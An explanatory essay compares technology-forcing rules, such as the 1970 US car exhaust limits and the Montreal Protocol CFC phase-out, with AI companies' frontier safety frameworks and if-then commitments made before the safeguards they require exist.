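# Committing to safety thresholds before any mitigation for them exists

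## Requirements written before anyone can meet them

Governments, and more recently artificial intelligence (AI) companies, sometimes adopt a safety requirement before anyone knows how to meet it. The best-known example in environmental law is from 1970, when the US Congress set limits on car exhaust that no existing technology could meet. In AI the practice began in 2023, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy requiring protections for more dangerous future models before it had worked out what those protections would be. Such a commitment sets a result to achieve and a date or event at which the duty begins. It also has a consequence, stated or not, if nobody has found a way to meet it by then.

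American lawmakers and judges have accepted requirements that industry had no known way to meet, despite two objections. A legislator who does not know whether compliance is possible cannot know what it will cost, and punishing a firm for failing to do the impossible seems pointless. Senator Edmund Muskie, who managed the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act in the Senate, argued that Congress should first establish what public health required, even if that meant asking industry for "what seems to be impossible at the present time". The U.S. Supreme Court quoted his speech in *Union Electric Co. v. EPA* (1976), where it held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not reject a state's clean-air plan on the ground that polluters had no feasible way to comply.

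The other reply is that a firm has little reason to pay for a pollution control that no rule requires, so a regulator who waits for the control to appear may wait forever. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981) that if judges demanded the same certainty about future technology as about current technology, the EPA could never set a limit until the technology was already available.

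Neither reply removes the difficulty. A regulator can usually assume that current practice can be improved, but not by how much, so it risks setting a standard that forces no improvement or one that nobody can meet.

### Forcing technology and following it

A technology-forcing standard is a legal requirement that existing technology cannot meet when the rule is written (Gerard and Lave, 2007, *Experiments in technology forcing*). The usual alternative is a standard based on the best technology already available, where the regulator looks at what good performers do and requires the rest to match them. For example, the EPA must require existing major sources of toxic air pollution to perform at least as well as the top 12 percent of similar sources already do (EPA, *Setting Emissions Standards Based on Technology Performance*).

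The two kinds of rule tend to produce different behaviour. McGarity's *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation* (1994) credits American catch-up rules on water pollution with very large cuts in industrial discharges. But firms met nearly all of the first round of those standards by adding existing equipment at the end of the pipe, and McGarity concludes that this approach rarely produces actual technological change.

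A regulator can order power plants to install a particular scrubber, or it can limit the grams of pollutant per unit of electricity and let engineers choose the method. Technology-forcing rules nearly always set limits, since nobody can prescribe a device that does not exist. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, stresses that under the Clean Air Act, firms could develop a new device or license someone else's, so long as they met the stated limits.

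The term "technology-forcing" is used more loosely than its definition suggests. *Environmental Rule Making in Action*, from the magazine *Resources*, applies it to laws that require the best technology available within economic limits, which many people would call the opposite. How far a standard goes beyond current technology also varies. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' climate science panel, describes a technology-forcing standard for refrigerators as one set slightly beyond present-day efficiency. The definition also covers demands for something nobody has ever built, which is a very different policy.

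### How far away the missing technique is

"Does not exist" covers at least three situations.

In the mildest case, somebody has already achieved the required result in a laboratory or on a prototype, but no factory makes the technology yet. The remaining work is to make it cheap and reliable and to mass-produce it. This can still fail or take longer than a statute allows, but nobody doubts that the result is physically possible.

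A technique is plausible but undemonstrated when engineers have a sound principle and can list the problems left to solve, but nobody has achieved the required result. The diesel filter at issue in the 1981 decision is an example. In 1980 the EPA set a soot limit for diesel cars of the 1985 model year, relying on a device that would trap soot and periodically burn it off. The most durable trap reported to the agency caught about 55 percent of the soot and had lasted 12,800 miles of gentle driving, while the car's expected useful life was 50,000 miles. The EPA called the remaining obstacles "engineering problems" whose solution depended more on resources than on any scientific breakthrough. General Motors replied that nobody could say when a successful system would arrive.

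The D.C. Circuit sided with the EPA. Under the court's test, the agency had to answer any theoretical objections to the method, identify the major steps still needed, and offer plausible reasons for believing that industry could complete each step in the time available. It did not have to solve the engineering problems itself. A distant deadline made the forecast less certain, but it also gave industry more time to do the work and gave the agency time to amend the standard before manufacturers committed to mass production.

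When there is no known way to meet a requirement, it fails the second part of that test, because nobody can list the steps or, therefore, say how long they will take. Meeting the requirement then depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet. McGarity calls it a "leap of faith" when an agency bans a product that has no available substitute and trusts the market to produce one. That trust may be reasonable where many firms could each try a different chemical, but it is harder to justify where the obstacle is a gap in basic understanding.

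Where a requirement falls on this scale depends on what people knew when they wrote it. Hindsight is a poor guide to that, because a device that every factory now makes may have looked hopeless at the time. Testimony from the period can also mislead, because the regulated firms usually have the best information and an interest in making the technique sound far off. In the diesel case, the manufacturers' own earlier forecasts had treated 1985 as possible, which counted against them.

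### What happens if nothing turns up

The default outcome is what happens if the deadline or threshold is reached before an adequate technique exists. It takes four main forms, and a single law may combine several.

- The firm pays a fine and carries on. The requirement then works as a price, and a firm for which the fine is cheaper than the research may simply pay.
- A regulator grants a waiver, meaning permission to miss the standard for a time or in part. Often an interim standard, weaker than the full one, applies in the meantime.
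- The law bars the new product but leaves existing ones alone. Cars already on the road keep running and plants already built keep operating.
- Everything that the rule covers stops, old and new, until it complies.

The Senate committee behind the 1970 Clean Air Act amendments wanted existing polluters either to meet the standard or to close, and on paper the amendments came close to requiring this. But states could still grant variances, or waivers, and the utility in *Union Electric* had obtained renewable one-year variances before it went to court. McGarity argues that the air-quality deadlines stopped forcing companies to develop new technology once it became apparent that the EPA would extend or ignore them. Because new controls are expensive to fit to old equipment, legislatures also tend to exempt existing plants and shift the burden to whoever builds next.

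Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, observes that a regulator trying to force cleaner technology may be unable to commit to a specific standard. Firms then decide how much to innovate based partly on how it will affect the rule they later face. If an industry expects that visible failure will win it a softer rule, it has a reason to fail visibly. The default that matters is therefore the one firms expect. A requirement's credibility is the degree to which those affected expect it to bind when it becomes costly.

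A harsher default does not automatically make a requirement more credible. McGarity favours bans before substitutes exist in some settings, especially where one substance causes the harm and inaction is dangerous, but calls them risky where failing to find a substitute would itself be a disaster. In the early 1970s, environmentalists wanted to ban the internal combustion engine, but Congress and the EPA would not risk carmakers finding no replacement.

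### If-then commitments and frontier safety frameworks

AI companies have adopted policies similar in form to these rules but without legal force. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability in an AI model, to safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as setting thresholds that trigger stronger controls on security and release. Regulators have often used a cruder trigger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, regardless of what the model can do.

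Frameworks are built from if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place first". The fullest introduction is the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023. Karnofsky uses an invented example, free of the commercial and legal considerations that shape a real company's text.

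The threshold in the example is the ability to coach an amateur through building a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky pictures someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give such a person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

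The company may therefore release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting the advice. It must also guard the model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its training to refuse.

The pause condition states when development or release must stop and when it may resume. Here, a company that cannot provide both safeguards may not release the model, or even store it, until it can. In practice, the company would probably have to halt further development at the first warning signs, because if it waits for proof, it will already have a model it promised not to store.

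In 2024 nobody could fully satisfy the release safeguard. Users could get around models' restrictions with certain patterns of dialogue, and Karnofsky described making models refuse reliably, without refusing nearly everything, as an open problem with no guarantee of when it would be solved. The safeguard therefore falls somewhere between "plausible but undemonstrated" and "no known route" on the scale above.

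The "if" half is uncertain too, which is less common in pollution law, where an instrument can measure emissions in grams per mile. Testers can't run the decisive experiment of asking amateurs to build a weapon, so they use substitutes, ranging from laboratory tasks with harmless organisms to written questions about biology. A model that fails the written questions is probably safe on this count, because they are easier than the real task, but passing them doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment paper therefore recommends a buffer, with safeguards due when tests suggest the threshold is near.

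A bigger difference from a statute is that the company itself writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, judges whether its safeguards suffice, and can rewrite the policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI evaluations, lists plans for periodic revision and for internal and external oversight among the policies' shared features. Some commitments also contain an escape clause, which lets the company relax its promise, for instance if a rival without similar rules is close to building a more capable model. Karnofsky defended such clauses as a way to keep careful companies from losing to careless ones, and did not expect voluntary promises alone to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities.

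A commitment can be taken literally even if the safeguard it requires is unspecified or unachievable. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does this and argues that companies should pause development because nobody knows which safeguards are appropriate. A company can also treat an unspecified safeguard as a plan to work something out in time. The two readings place about the same burden on a company until a model reaches the threshold, after which the burdens differ greatly.

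Anthropic (2026), looking back on its own policy, gives several reasons for naming a threshold before knowing the safeguard. It wanted to make staff treat safeguards as conditions of launching a model. It hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence of danger that could persuade other companies and governments, and that voluntary rules might become industry standards or inform law. It expected some safeguards to be beyond any single company, and was counting on governments to help with those by the time they were needed.

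Not all of these aims require a believable commitment to pause. A research target can change budgets and hiring even if everyone privately expects the deadline to slip. The Carnegie Endowment paper emphasizes this use in planning, because a company that expects a dangerous ability in a given number of years can work backwards to the staff and security it will need. But a danger signal is only as good as the tests behind it, and preparing for legislation depends on legislators, who have not promised to act.

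Another, less flattering reason is that the promise requires little of a company at first. Karnofsky presents this as an advantage. People who think the danger is imminent can agree on a conditional rule with people who think it will never come, because the doubters expect the rule to require little beyond some testing. But if many people support a commitment because they expect it never to apply, they have had little reason to resist it so far.

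The same questions apply to a statute about exhaust and a company's promise about a model: what the drafters required and of whom, what engineers knew at the time about how to do it, who could waive or rewrite the requirement, and what would happen by default if nobody acted. The last question is whether the technique arrived, the deadline moved, or the requirement disappeared. Even if the technique arrived, judging the regulation's effect means asking, as Johnson points out, whether the technology would have emerged without it. Requirements can also fail for reasons other than technical difficulty. Gerard and Lave compared two American mandates on carmakers that had very different results, and traced the difference to politics and implementation rather than to the complexity or cost of the devices.

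## The 1970 American car emission standards

The exhaust limits in the Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970 were the more successful of the two mandates that Gerard and Lave compared. By the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit at least 90 percent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the rules allowed for 1970 models. By 1976 they also had to emit 90 percent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 cars. The limits came to 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides, and cars had to meet them for 50,000 miles.

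Meeting all three limits together was much harder than meeting any one. Hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) and carbon monoxide come from incomplete burning, so a hotter and more complete burn reduces them. But heat also makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides.

The carmakers said they could not meet the required levels. Lee Iacocca of Ford and other executives warned that the 90 percent cut "could prevent continued production of automobiles" (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*).

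### What engineers knew in 1970

Carmakers eventually met the limits with the catalytic converter, a device that was already about two decades old. It is a canister in the exhaust pipe containing a metal that speeds up the reactions turning pollutants into harmless gases. An article on the website Resilience names Eugene Houdry, a French-born engineer, as its inventor. Leaded petrol quickly ruined his early version.

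In 1957 a joint industry group of carmakers' researchers reported that oxidising catalysts were the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons from exhaust, according to *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history of the converter written for the US Department of Transportation. The group warned readers not to expect converters on cars soon. It listed problems with noise, heat, size, slow warm-up and lead, and had not studied nitrogen oxides.

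California then tried technology forcing on a small scale. A 1963 law let the state require exhaust controls on new cars within a year of certifying that practical, affordable devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not install such controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them oxidising catalysts from independent suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could install their own equipment on 1966 models. They changed the spark timing and the fuel mixture, and most added an air pump, but none used a catalyst. Many independent developers then left the field, complaining that California's process was too unreliable to justify the investment, according to the Air & Waste Management Association (2009).

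Congress had some reason to discount the industry's forecasts. In 1967 the federal health secretary testified that emission-control technology tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, and the case ended in a settlement.

The technology for cutting hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions was fairly close to ready, closer than the technology for cutting nitrogen oxides. Catalytic converters worked, but nobody had shown that one would last 50,000 miles on an ordinary car or that factories could make millions of them.

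### How the catalysts work

In an oxidation catalyst, exhaust mixed with extra air flows over platinum, or platinum and palladium. Carbon monoxide reacts with oxygen to form carbon dioxide, and hydrocarbons become carbon dioxide and water. The metal needs a large surface area in contact with the gas, so manufacturers coated it onto ceramic pellets, which General Motors preferred, or onto a ceramic honeycomb like the one developed by Corning, a glass and ceramics company. This type of catalyst doesn't remove nitrogen oxides, so carmakers controlled those by feeding some exhaust back into the engine to lower the combustion temperature, which increased fuel consumption and reduced performance.

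Lead was the main obstacle that carmakers could not remove themselves. Refiners added lead compounds to petrol, and these settled on the catalyst's metal and stopped it working. The 1957 group had thought it more practical to invent a lead-resistant catalyst than to remove lead from petrol. In December 1972 the EPA instead issued a rule to make petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon generally available by July 1974. Without this rule, carmakers would have depended on a fuel that nobody was required to sell. Texaco doubted that it could deliver petrol with less than 0.07 grams per gallon to service stations.

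A three-way catalyst treats all three pollutants in one unit. It adds rhodium, a metal that helps turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen by removing their oxygen. This is hard to combine with the reactions that treat hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, which need oxygen. The workable mixture is 14.7 parts air to 1 part fuel, according to an article by Constance Holden of the magazine *Science* that Muskie (1975) placed in the Congressional Record under the heading *Clean Air Act*. Nitrogen oxides pass through untreated if there is more air, and hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide do if there is less.

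No ordinary carburettor could hold the mixture so steady. Engineers solved this with an oxygen sensor in the exhaust, connected to a small computer that kept correcting the fuel supply. The catalyst supplier Universal Oil Products proposed a three-way converter in 1973. Dexter thinks serious work on the whole system became possible only when the electronics were cheap and widely available.

### The one-year suspension and the 1972 refusal

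Congress included what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". A manufacturer could ask the head of the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year, and he could agree only if he found all of the following:

- the suspension was essential to the public interest, or to public health or welfare;
- the company had made all good-faith efforts to comply;
- the company had established that effective technology was not available, or not available early enough;
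- a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences, and other information, had not indicated that the technology was available.

Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors applied in the spring of 1972. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, refused them all on 12 May, mainly because he thought they had not shown that the technology was unavailable.

The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) shows that his evidence was thin. The EPA had data on 500 test vehicles, including many from catalyst makers and other carmakers it had subpoenaed. Only one car had met both limits, and none had run 50,000 miles. The National Academy had concluded in January 1972 that the necessary technology was not yet available, though it thought the larger manufacturers might meet the limits by 1975 under certain conditions, including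 replacement catalysts and low-lead fuel.

The EPA predicted a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor, with adjustments for leaded fuel, for differences between prototypes and production cars, and for one replacement of the catalyst. The factors for Ford were 0.80 and 0.83, which implied that the car would get cleaner with age, whereas the National Academy had used a factor of 2.5. General Motors had no test car with the preferred catalyst, so the EPA estimated the emissions of one by applying the efficiency of converters tested mostly on Fords to the raw exhaust of a General Motors engine. The forecast for the three biggest carmakers was therefore based on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

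### The court's ruling and the 1973 compromise

Four of the companies sued, and in February 1973 the court sent the decision back. It rejected their argument that "available" meant available on the day they applied, since engineers could keep improving a device during the two years before production. But the companies had test results and the EPA had only a prediction, so the EPA had to show that its method was reliable, and the judges did not think it had.

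Much of the opinion concerns whether wrongly refusing to suspend the limits would be worse than wrongly suspending them. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued for refusing, because the agency could relax the limits later if the technology failed to arrive but probably could not undo an unnecessary suspension. The D.C. Circuit concluded that a wrong refusal would be worse. A late relaxation would hurt whichever company had done most to comply, because its cars would cost more and drive worse than its competitors' cars. Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors at the time. The environmental harm from waiting also looked small, since 1974 cars already had to emit 80 percent less hydrocarbons and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars.

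By law, the EPA could not certify a car that missed the limits, which gave it the power to shut down the industry. The court wrote that this authority "would undoubtedly never be exercised", because about one American job in seven depended on car production. Senator Muskie had told the Senate that he expected Congress to step in first. The court still insisted that the 1976 deadline was absolute, and argued that a short, limited suspension would make it easier to hold firm afterwards.

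I think that last argument is hard to square with the one before it, and events did not bear it out.

The EPA held new hearings and granted the one-year suspension on 11 April 1973. Interim standards for 1975 allowed 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, with stricter limits for California. The EPA estimated that the interim standards would take California two-thirds of the way to the original requirement and the rest of the country halfway, *Time* reported. Every new car sold in California would need a catalyst, but Ruckelshaus expected that only about 10 percent of those sold elsewhere would. He wanted the companies to use the extra year to learn how to mass-produce converters. In July the EPA also postponed the nitrogen oxide limit by a year.

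### Suppliers and rivals who contradicted the carmakers

Companies other than the carmakers also had evidence about what was feasible, and a reason to publish it. At the 1972 hearings Engelhard, a precious-metals company that made catalysts, said that its converter had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles on the road. Ford, its development partner, objected that the test had used lead-free petrol and a special ash-free oil, neither of which drivers would be able to buy in 1975. Later that year Engelhard announced a full 50,000-mile run. Ford repeated its objection and added that Engelhard had not followed the EPA's driving cycle. Dexter notes that by then Ford had contracted with Engelhard for up to 60 percent of the converters it would need for its 1975 to 1977 models.

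Contradicting a customer was risky. Engelhard officials said Chrysler had dropped the company as a supplier to punish it for speaking out, while Chrysler said the reason was economic. Catalyst makers had their own bias, since the limits would create a large market for them. Ford's complaint about the fuel was also fair until the EPA's lead rule took effect.

In December 1972 the EPA certified that a Honda engine met the original 1975 standards without a catalyst. The engine lit a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, which then ignited a much leaner mixture and burned it more completely. Ford and Chrysler both licensed the design. The certification proved that some cars could comply, but it left open whether Detroit's could, because most observers thought the design suited only small cars. The engine would also have needed more equipment to meet the strictest nitrogen oxide limit.

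General Motors was probably the most damaging witness. In 1973 it was still calling catalysts on its 1975 models out of the question, according to Holden's article. But when Ford and Chrysler asked Congress later that year to freeze the 1974 limits for several years, General Motors testified that converters were ready and would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price. Engineers had been detuning engines to reduce pollution, and with a converter cleaning the exhaust, they could tune for efficiency again. This mattered to General Motors because its 1974 cars had the worst fuel economy of any American manufacturer's. The company had also spent about $215 million on converters, by one estimate, and wanted to recover the money.

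As a result, far more than 10 percent of 1975 cars had converters. Dexter reports them on 70 percent of Ford's cars, 75 percent of Chrysler's and all of General Motors', though Holden puts General Motors at 85 percent.

### The delays of 1974, 1975 and 1977

In 1974, Congress kept the interim standards and postponed the full hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to 1977 and the nitrogen oxide limit to 1978. It also allowed the EPA one more one-year suspension, which Russell Train, Ruckelshaus's successor, used in early 1975.

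Train's reason was that the new technique, the oxidation catalyst, turned sulphur from petrol into sulphuric acid. Cars with catalysts emitted up to ten times as much of the acid as cars without them. An EPA researcher was already telling Holden that the risk looked overblown, and Dexter records that the feared emissions never materialised. By this time feasibility was no longer the main dispute. Holden wrote that research by the EPA and the National Academy left little doubt that the full limits were technically achievable. The carmakers were now asking for a five-year freeze, mostly because of cost, fuel economy and jobs.

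In June 1976 California's air regulator announced that a Volvo with a three-way catalyst had met the original limits. Four test cars averaged 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides per mile, after an allowance for 50,000 miles of wear. They also used less fuel than the more polluting Volvos on sale in other states. The year before, a General Motors vice-president had called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility".

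Critics in the industry pointed out that California's test procedure was easier than the federal one, that the oxygen sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, and that the system relied on expensive fuel injection. They also doubted that it would work on engines with more cylinders than Volvo's four. These were reasonable objections to requiring the system on every car the next year, but much weaker reasons to abandon the limits. Within two years, General Motors was planning to fit three-way converters to its whole 1981 range.

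The 1977 amendments set the final dates, which the table compares with the original ones. The table is based on the timeline in EPA's *Milestones* and the later standards that Lee and colleagues list.

| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) and model year | When the limit was met | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 by 1975 | 1980 | Interim limit of 1.5 from 1975 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 by 1975 | 1981 | Interim limit of 15 from 1975 |
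| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 by 1976 | Not until a new standard began to phase in with 1994 models | Limit raised to 1.0, which cars met in 1981 |

Dexter's version of the 1977 schedule sets the carbon monoxide limit at 7 grams in 1981 and 3.4 grams in 1982. In either version, the two pollutants that oxidation catalysts could handle came under control five to seven years late, and the third took about eighteen years.

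The new nitrogen oxide limit of 1.0 gram meant a cut of roughly 75 percent instead of 90. Technical difficulty was only part of the reason for the change. Ruckelshaus had said in 1973 that new medical evidence showed the original limit was unreasonably strict, although by 1975 other research suggested that these gases were more dangerous than people had thought. The Volvo results show that at least some cars could meet the original limit when Congress gave it up.

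### What the patent record shows

Lee and colleagues looked for the law's effect in patents. They searched US records by keyword and patent class, and found 2,098 successful applications by firms for car emission controls between 1970 and 1998. They measured the strictness of regulation by the estimated cost of the control equipment on each car. They tested whether higher costs went with more patents in each of seven periods, controlling for overall patenting in car technology.

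Patent applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s. The statistical link was positive and significant in two periods, 1970–73 (coefficient 0.061, standard error 0.014) and 1990–93 (0.003, standard error 0.001), which followed the two laws that required the largest improvements. It was slightly negative for 1978–81, after Congress had postponed the limits again. The early effect appeared among both carmakers and suppliers. Among six leading American firms, the coefficient for this effect fell from 0.040 to 0.025 when the model accounted for foreign patenting, and was then only weakly significant.

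The pattern fits the view that strict rules led to invention, but the study is weak evidence for it. The data begin in 1970, the year of the law, so they cannot show whether patenting was already rising. Lee and colleagues also assumed that equipment costs stayed constant from 1970 to 1972, so the largest coefficient rests on little variation. Patenting may have fallen after the mid-1970s because delays to the standards reduced the pressure or, as they suggest, because the industry had already worked out the main elements of the three-way catalyst.

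### Whether the deadline caused the converter

The deadline did not cause the invention of the catalytic converter, since Houdry's device, the 1957 research and the catalysts that California certified in 1964 all came before it. Universal Oil Products had started its converter programme in 1957, and Engelhard had started its own in 1964.

The law led carmakers to use the catalytic converter. They had passed over certified catalysts in the 1960s because engine adjustments were enough to meet the limits at the time. Adjustments could not achieve a 90 percent cut in most of their cars, and the new requirement gave suppliers a reason to solve the durability problem and build factories. Johnson considers it unlikely that the companies would have tackled emissions without regulation. The converter's fuel savings won over General Motors, but they came mainly from reversing losses caused by earlier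 emission controls, so without any limits the company would have had little fuel to save by adopting it.

The federal deadline is harder to separate from other pressures. California's rules guaranteed a market for catalysts in 1975, and the *Resilience* article argues that the technology would have developed more slowly without the state. Volvo and Saab introduced the three-way system there. Both companies were losing American sales because of rising Swedish costs and wanted a technical advantage. Dexter calls the outcome a "fortuitous mix of circumstances" and suggests that federal limits might have been much weaker if foreign firms had not shown that the system could be mass-produced.

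The deadlines may also have influenced which technology carmakers adopted. Congress had hoped they would investigate new kinds of engine. A study by Columbia, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommended delaying the final standards because they would otherwise lock companies into catalysts and leave no money for alternatives. A former EPA official replied that Detroit's carmakers had been promising a better engine since the 1950s. Nobody can say what a slower schedule would have produced, but a short deadline favours the most readily available solution, which was the catalytic converter.

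Gerard and Lave emphasise how the government implemented the law. They compare it with a 1969 requirement for airbags, which took nearly twenty years to become compulsory. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, summarise an earlier version of the argument, in which the EPA was more credible because it needed an act of Congress to grant further delays, while the car-safety agency could postpone its own rule. They object that this treats the technologies as a black box. A company can introduce a first version of a device long before it and its suppliers have made it work well, so the arrival of both devices on the market in the early 1970s does not show that they were equally ready.

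The EPA's limited discretion may have made the standards less credible to Chrysler. Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, suggested that the company may have held back on research because it did not believe the law would be enforced, according to a 2008 summary quoted in Hudson's *Regulator credibility*. General Motors and Ford invested heavily. The EPA could offer only a one-year extension or a shutdown, which left it in a weak position if companies did not believe it would choose the shutdown. Chrysler was right that the full limits would be delayed, but it still had to buy converters for three-quarters of its 1975 cars.

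## Phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals before substitutes were ready

While Congress kept postponing its limits for cars, governments tightened theirs under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They first agreed to halve their use of the main ones over about ten years. By 1992 they had replaced that target with a near-complete ban that took effect sooner.

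Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, blow foam, propel sprays and clean circuit boards. Halons, a related family containing bromine, put out fires. Both last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where they release chlorine or bromine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules, and with less ozone, more of the sun's ultraviolet light reaches the ground.

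CFCs were hard to replace because they were cheap and didn't burn, poison people or corrode equipment. Chemists looking for substitutes mostly tried to keep the molecule's structure and remove chlorine. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does much less harm to ozone. Replacing both gives HFC-32, which has no chlorine. The two families of substitute, HCFCs and HFCs, had been known for decades, but a small change to a molecule could make it toxic.

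### What existed in 1987

Aerosol sprays were the easy use. The United States had banned CFCs from most of them in 1978, and companies had switched to pumps and other propellants. The other uses varied a great deal:

- In refrigeration and air conditioning, factories already made HCFC-22 on a large scale, and some equipment could switch to it easily. For car air conditioners and household refrigerators, the main hope was HFC-134a, which existed only in the laboratory. In 1988 the trade press did not expect commercial production before 1993, according to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.
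- Foam makers could use HCFC-22 in some packaging, and American regulators approved it for fast-food containers in 1988. Most other foams needed HCFCs that were not yet on the market.
- Electronics companies used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and chemical firms thought it would be the hardest CFC to replace. DuPont had put a promising solvent into safety tests, only to find that it was highly toxic to laboratory animals, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in 1988. The US military also required its suppliers to use CFC solvents.
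- In fire suppression, no general replacement for halons was close. The New Mexico Engineering Research Institute's *Halocarbons as Halon replacements*, a first review of candidate chemicals, covers work that began in December 1988.
- Asthma patients had no CFC-free version of the pressurised inhaler. Replacements were still unavailable in 1996, according to APCTT's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016).

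Refrigeration and foam mostly needed testing, new factories and redesigned equipment. For the other three uses, nobody could name the substitute.

### The schedule

The table gives the dates for developed countries, based on *Chlorofluorocarbons and Halons that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1989), *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* and Falkner. Developing countries generally had about ten years longer.

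| Chemicals | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Freeze at 1986 level by 1989, 20% cut by 1993–94, 50% cut by 1998–99 | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze at 1986 level from 1992 | End by 2000 | End by 1994 |
| Methyl chloroform, a solvent | No limit | End by 2005 | End by 1996 |
| HCFCs | No limit | Voluntary end by 2040, or 2020 if possible | Binding phase-out, with some uses until 2030 |

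The Montreal Protocol's original limits were strictest for the chemicals whose substitutes were closest to ready. Countries only had to stop increasing their use of halons, which do several times as much damage to the ozone layer per tonne as CFCs.

### DuPont stops its research and starts again

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, began looking for alternatives in the mid-1970s and spent about $70 million on the search in the second half of the decade. It published its findings in 1980, the same year the EPA proposed limiting CFCs in uses other than aerosols. DuPont (1986) later recalled that several compounds had passed its environmental safety criteria and suited some, but not all, existing uses.

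The pressure on producers then eased, because new reports from the National Academy of Sciences cut the predicted loss of ozone from 10–15 percent to 2–4 percent and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation. DuPont withdrew its funding, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997). Other producers also gave up in about 1981, according to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023), which relies on Parson's history of the ozone negotiations. The producers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and saw little sign of a rule that would make anyone buy them. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete".

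In 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The next year Joe Steed and another DuPont scientist calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost any assumptions. Steed and Kevin Fay, who directed an alliance of CFC producers and users, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits. It also revived its research on substitutes, spending over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. It sold its first HFC refrigerants in 1991, two years earlier than the trade press had forecast for HFC-134a.

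This is good evidence that expected regulation drives research, but scientific alarm and the threat of regulation faded together in the early 1980s and returned together after 1985, so the dates alone don't show which one drove it. The economics favour regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's main CFCs earned little and that it expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price. A refrigerator manufacturer would not pay that much because of alarming data about the stratosphere while CFCs were still on sale, but a limit on CFC production could force it to.

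Dugoua looked for the same effect across the whole industry, counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes. There were few before 1987, and the trend was flat. Afterwards, each substitute appeared in almost 30 more patents a year on average. To rule out a general boom in chemical research, she compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals that the treaty did not affect. By this comparison, the treaty raised patenting by about 400 percent and articles by 500 percent. A second method, which built a closer comparison group from the same pollutants, gave increases of 135 and 180 percent.

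The gap between those estimates is a reason not to rely on any single figure, but both methods show an effect in the same direction. Firm evidence that CFCs caused the ozone hole arrived within months of the treaty, so both methods have trouble separating the effects of the two. Dugoua partly addresses this by showing that patents rose about as much for substitutes that never went into consumer products, for which public alarm should have mattered least.

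### Why the targets got stricter

The first target was modest. Dugoua describes it as what industry thought it could achieve with enough investment. Companies could make some of the early cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs, wasting less and taking them out of sprays. A minister told Parliament that Britain had halved its production and consumption by the end of 1989, ten years early (Hansard (1990)). Each success made the next target look less risky, while new measurements showed that ozone was disappearing faster than expected.

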